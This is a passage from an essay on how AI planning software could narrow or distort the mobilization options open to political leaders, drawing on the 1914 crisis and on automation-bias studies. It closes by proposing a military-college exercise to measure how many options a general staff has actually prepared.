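A second staff that reported to civilians could review the rejected drafts and rank them again by the government's own priorities. Kaysen, and later Kissinger's staff, did similar work on American nuclear plans, but slowly. Software could speed this up if the second staff had the same railway and supply records as the first, but it would help very little if that staff saw only the finished shortlist.

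### Verdicts that leaders cannot check

A minister told by an AI system that a general mobilization could not follow a partial one would be no better able to test the claim than Sazonov was when Yanushkevich made it. The minister might trust the claim too much or dismiss it too quickly.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured both errors in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked briefly at an aircraft, decided whether it was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey.

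After adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, they estimated that members of the public followed wrong AI advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, at similar rates. Some people who rejected it may have been confident in their first answer. The cadets had studied AI at the academy, which may explain why they were harder to mislead, but Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

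These results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide. In the harder rounds, the researchers hid one of the features needed to identify the aircraft, so nobody could check the advice. Sazonov's position was closer to the harder rounds. People who can't check advice have to rely on the adviser's reputation, and the cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. Relying on reputation is reasonable when a system has a long record of correct answers, but no system or general staff has such a record for mobilizations, because countries seldom carry them out.

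The physicians who were shown treatments to avoid came closest to being told that an option was infeasible. When the software wrongly warned them against good treatments, they chose those treatments less often than physicians without advice did (4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5%).

Ignoring such verdicts would be no safer. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. A foreign minister who distrusted every technical objection might order a mobilization that really would collapse.

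An AI system could make its conclusions easier to question by showing what they assume. It could estimate the delay caused by switching from partial to general mobilization, rather than report only that the switch was impossible. In an invented example, a switch on day 5 would make the northern armies nine days late if the railways held no trains back, but two days late if they reserved a tenth of their trains. Sazonov could then have asked a railway officer whether the trains could be reserved, and decided for himself whether two days mattered.

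The assumptions would need to be presented carefully. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study of accidents involving cars, airliners and air defence, cites research in which users resisted bad advice best when the design made them examine it and check it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. A list of two hundred assumptions might therefore do more harm than good, and it would be better to show the two or three that would reverse the verdict if they were wrong. Kahn and colleagues add that organizations need suitable training and procedures. Even careful officers can correct little if standing orders require them to accept the machine's answer.

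### From experiments to real staffs

The crisis simulations are better evidence of what models recommend than of what they could invent, because the models had to choose from fixed lists. A staff officer can ask a model for something new, edit the draft and ask again. The models were also older than the best ones in use by December 2026. For both reasons, the exact rates of escalation are probably a poor guide to current planning systems. Advice is more likely to keep depending on the wording of the question and the options in it, since researchers found this in several generations of models from different companies.

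The experiments with people involved quick decisions that had a right answer. Participants saw each aircraft for seven or ten seconds, and the physicians typically took under two minutes per case. Ministers in a crisis usually have days, and they have colleagues who may spot a mistake or may all repeat it. No panel of experts can tell them afterwards which choice was best. The medical results on shortlists and warnings therefore justify testing for the same effects in a military staff, but do not yet justify banning shortlists.

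### A test that counts prepared options

The American trials of planning software mainly measured its speed and how many of its plans were viable. A test of how it affects the options open to political leaders would have to measure which options a government could actually order. Military colleges could run such a test as an exercise.

Each team would act as the general staff of an invented country with two hostile neighbours allied to each other. It would have several weeks to prepare for war, with fixed staff hours, trains and supplies. Some teams would have no AI, and others would have an AI planning system. Further groups would each add one remedy, such as an order to plan for excluded contingencies, several models with different starting assumptions, or a second team working for the civilian leader.

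The crisis would then begin, and an experienced official playing the leader would ask for something the teams had not expected, such as pressure on only one neighbour. Controllers would simulate each team's orders using only the assignments, stocks, timetables and allied agreements the team had arranged beforehand. On day 2, 5 or 10, chosen at random, they would order a switch to full mobilization and measure the delay. An option would count as prepared if it began on time, achieved its purpose and kept that delay below a limit set in advance.

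The controllers would treat plans as different options only if they differed in ways that mattered to the leader, such as whom they threatened and what they left open. Suppose that a team produces 100 drafts, of which 90 are versions of full mobilization, five are partial mobilizations and five involve no mobilization. Schaeffer and colleagues used a formula for the effective number of ideas that counts rare ones for less. With pᵢ as the share of each idea, it gives

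exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) ≈ 1.5

The 100 drafts would therefore contain about one and a half distinct ideas. If full mobilization were the only option that worked in the simulation, the team would have one prepared option.

Before seeing the results, the leader would say which options he believed were ready. The controllers would plant a false claim that a workable option was infeasible and record whether anyone challenged it. These steps would show whether the leader understood his choices, which counting the options alone cannot show.

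Suppose the limited measure worked for 20% of the teams in one group and 60% in another. The test would need about 23 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 115 teams for five groups. The organizers might begin with two groups and add the others over several years.

They should also test every team's main plan in a war against both neighbours, because time and trains used for a second option are not available for the first. If the teams with more options did much worse in that war, the government would have to decide how much military strength to give up for the extra options.
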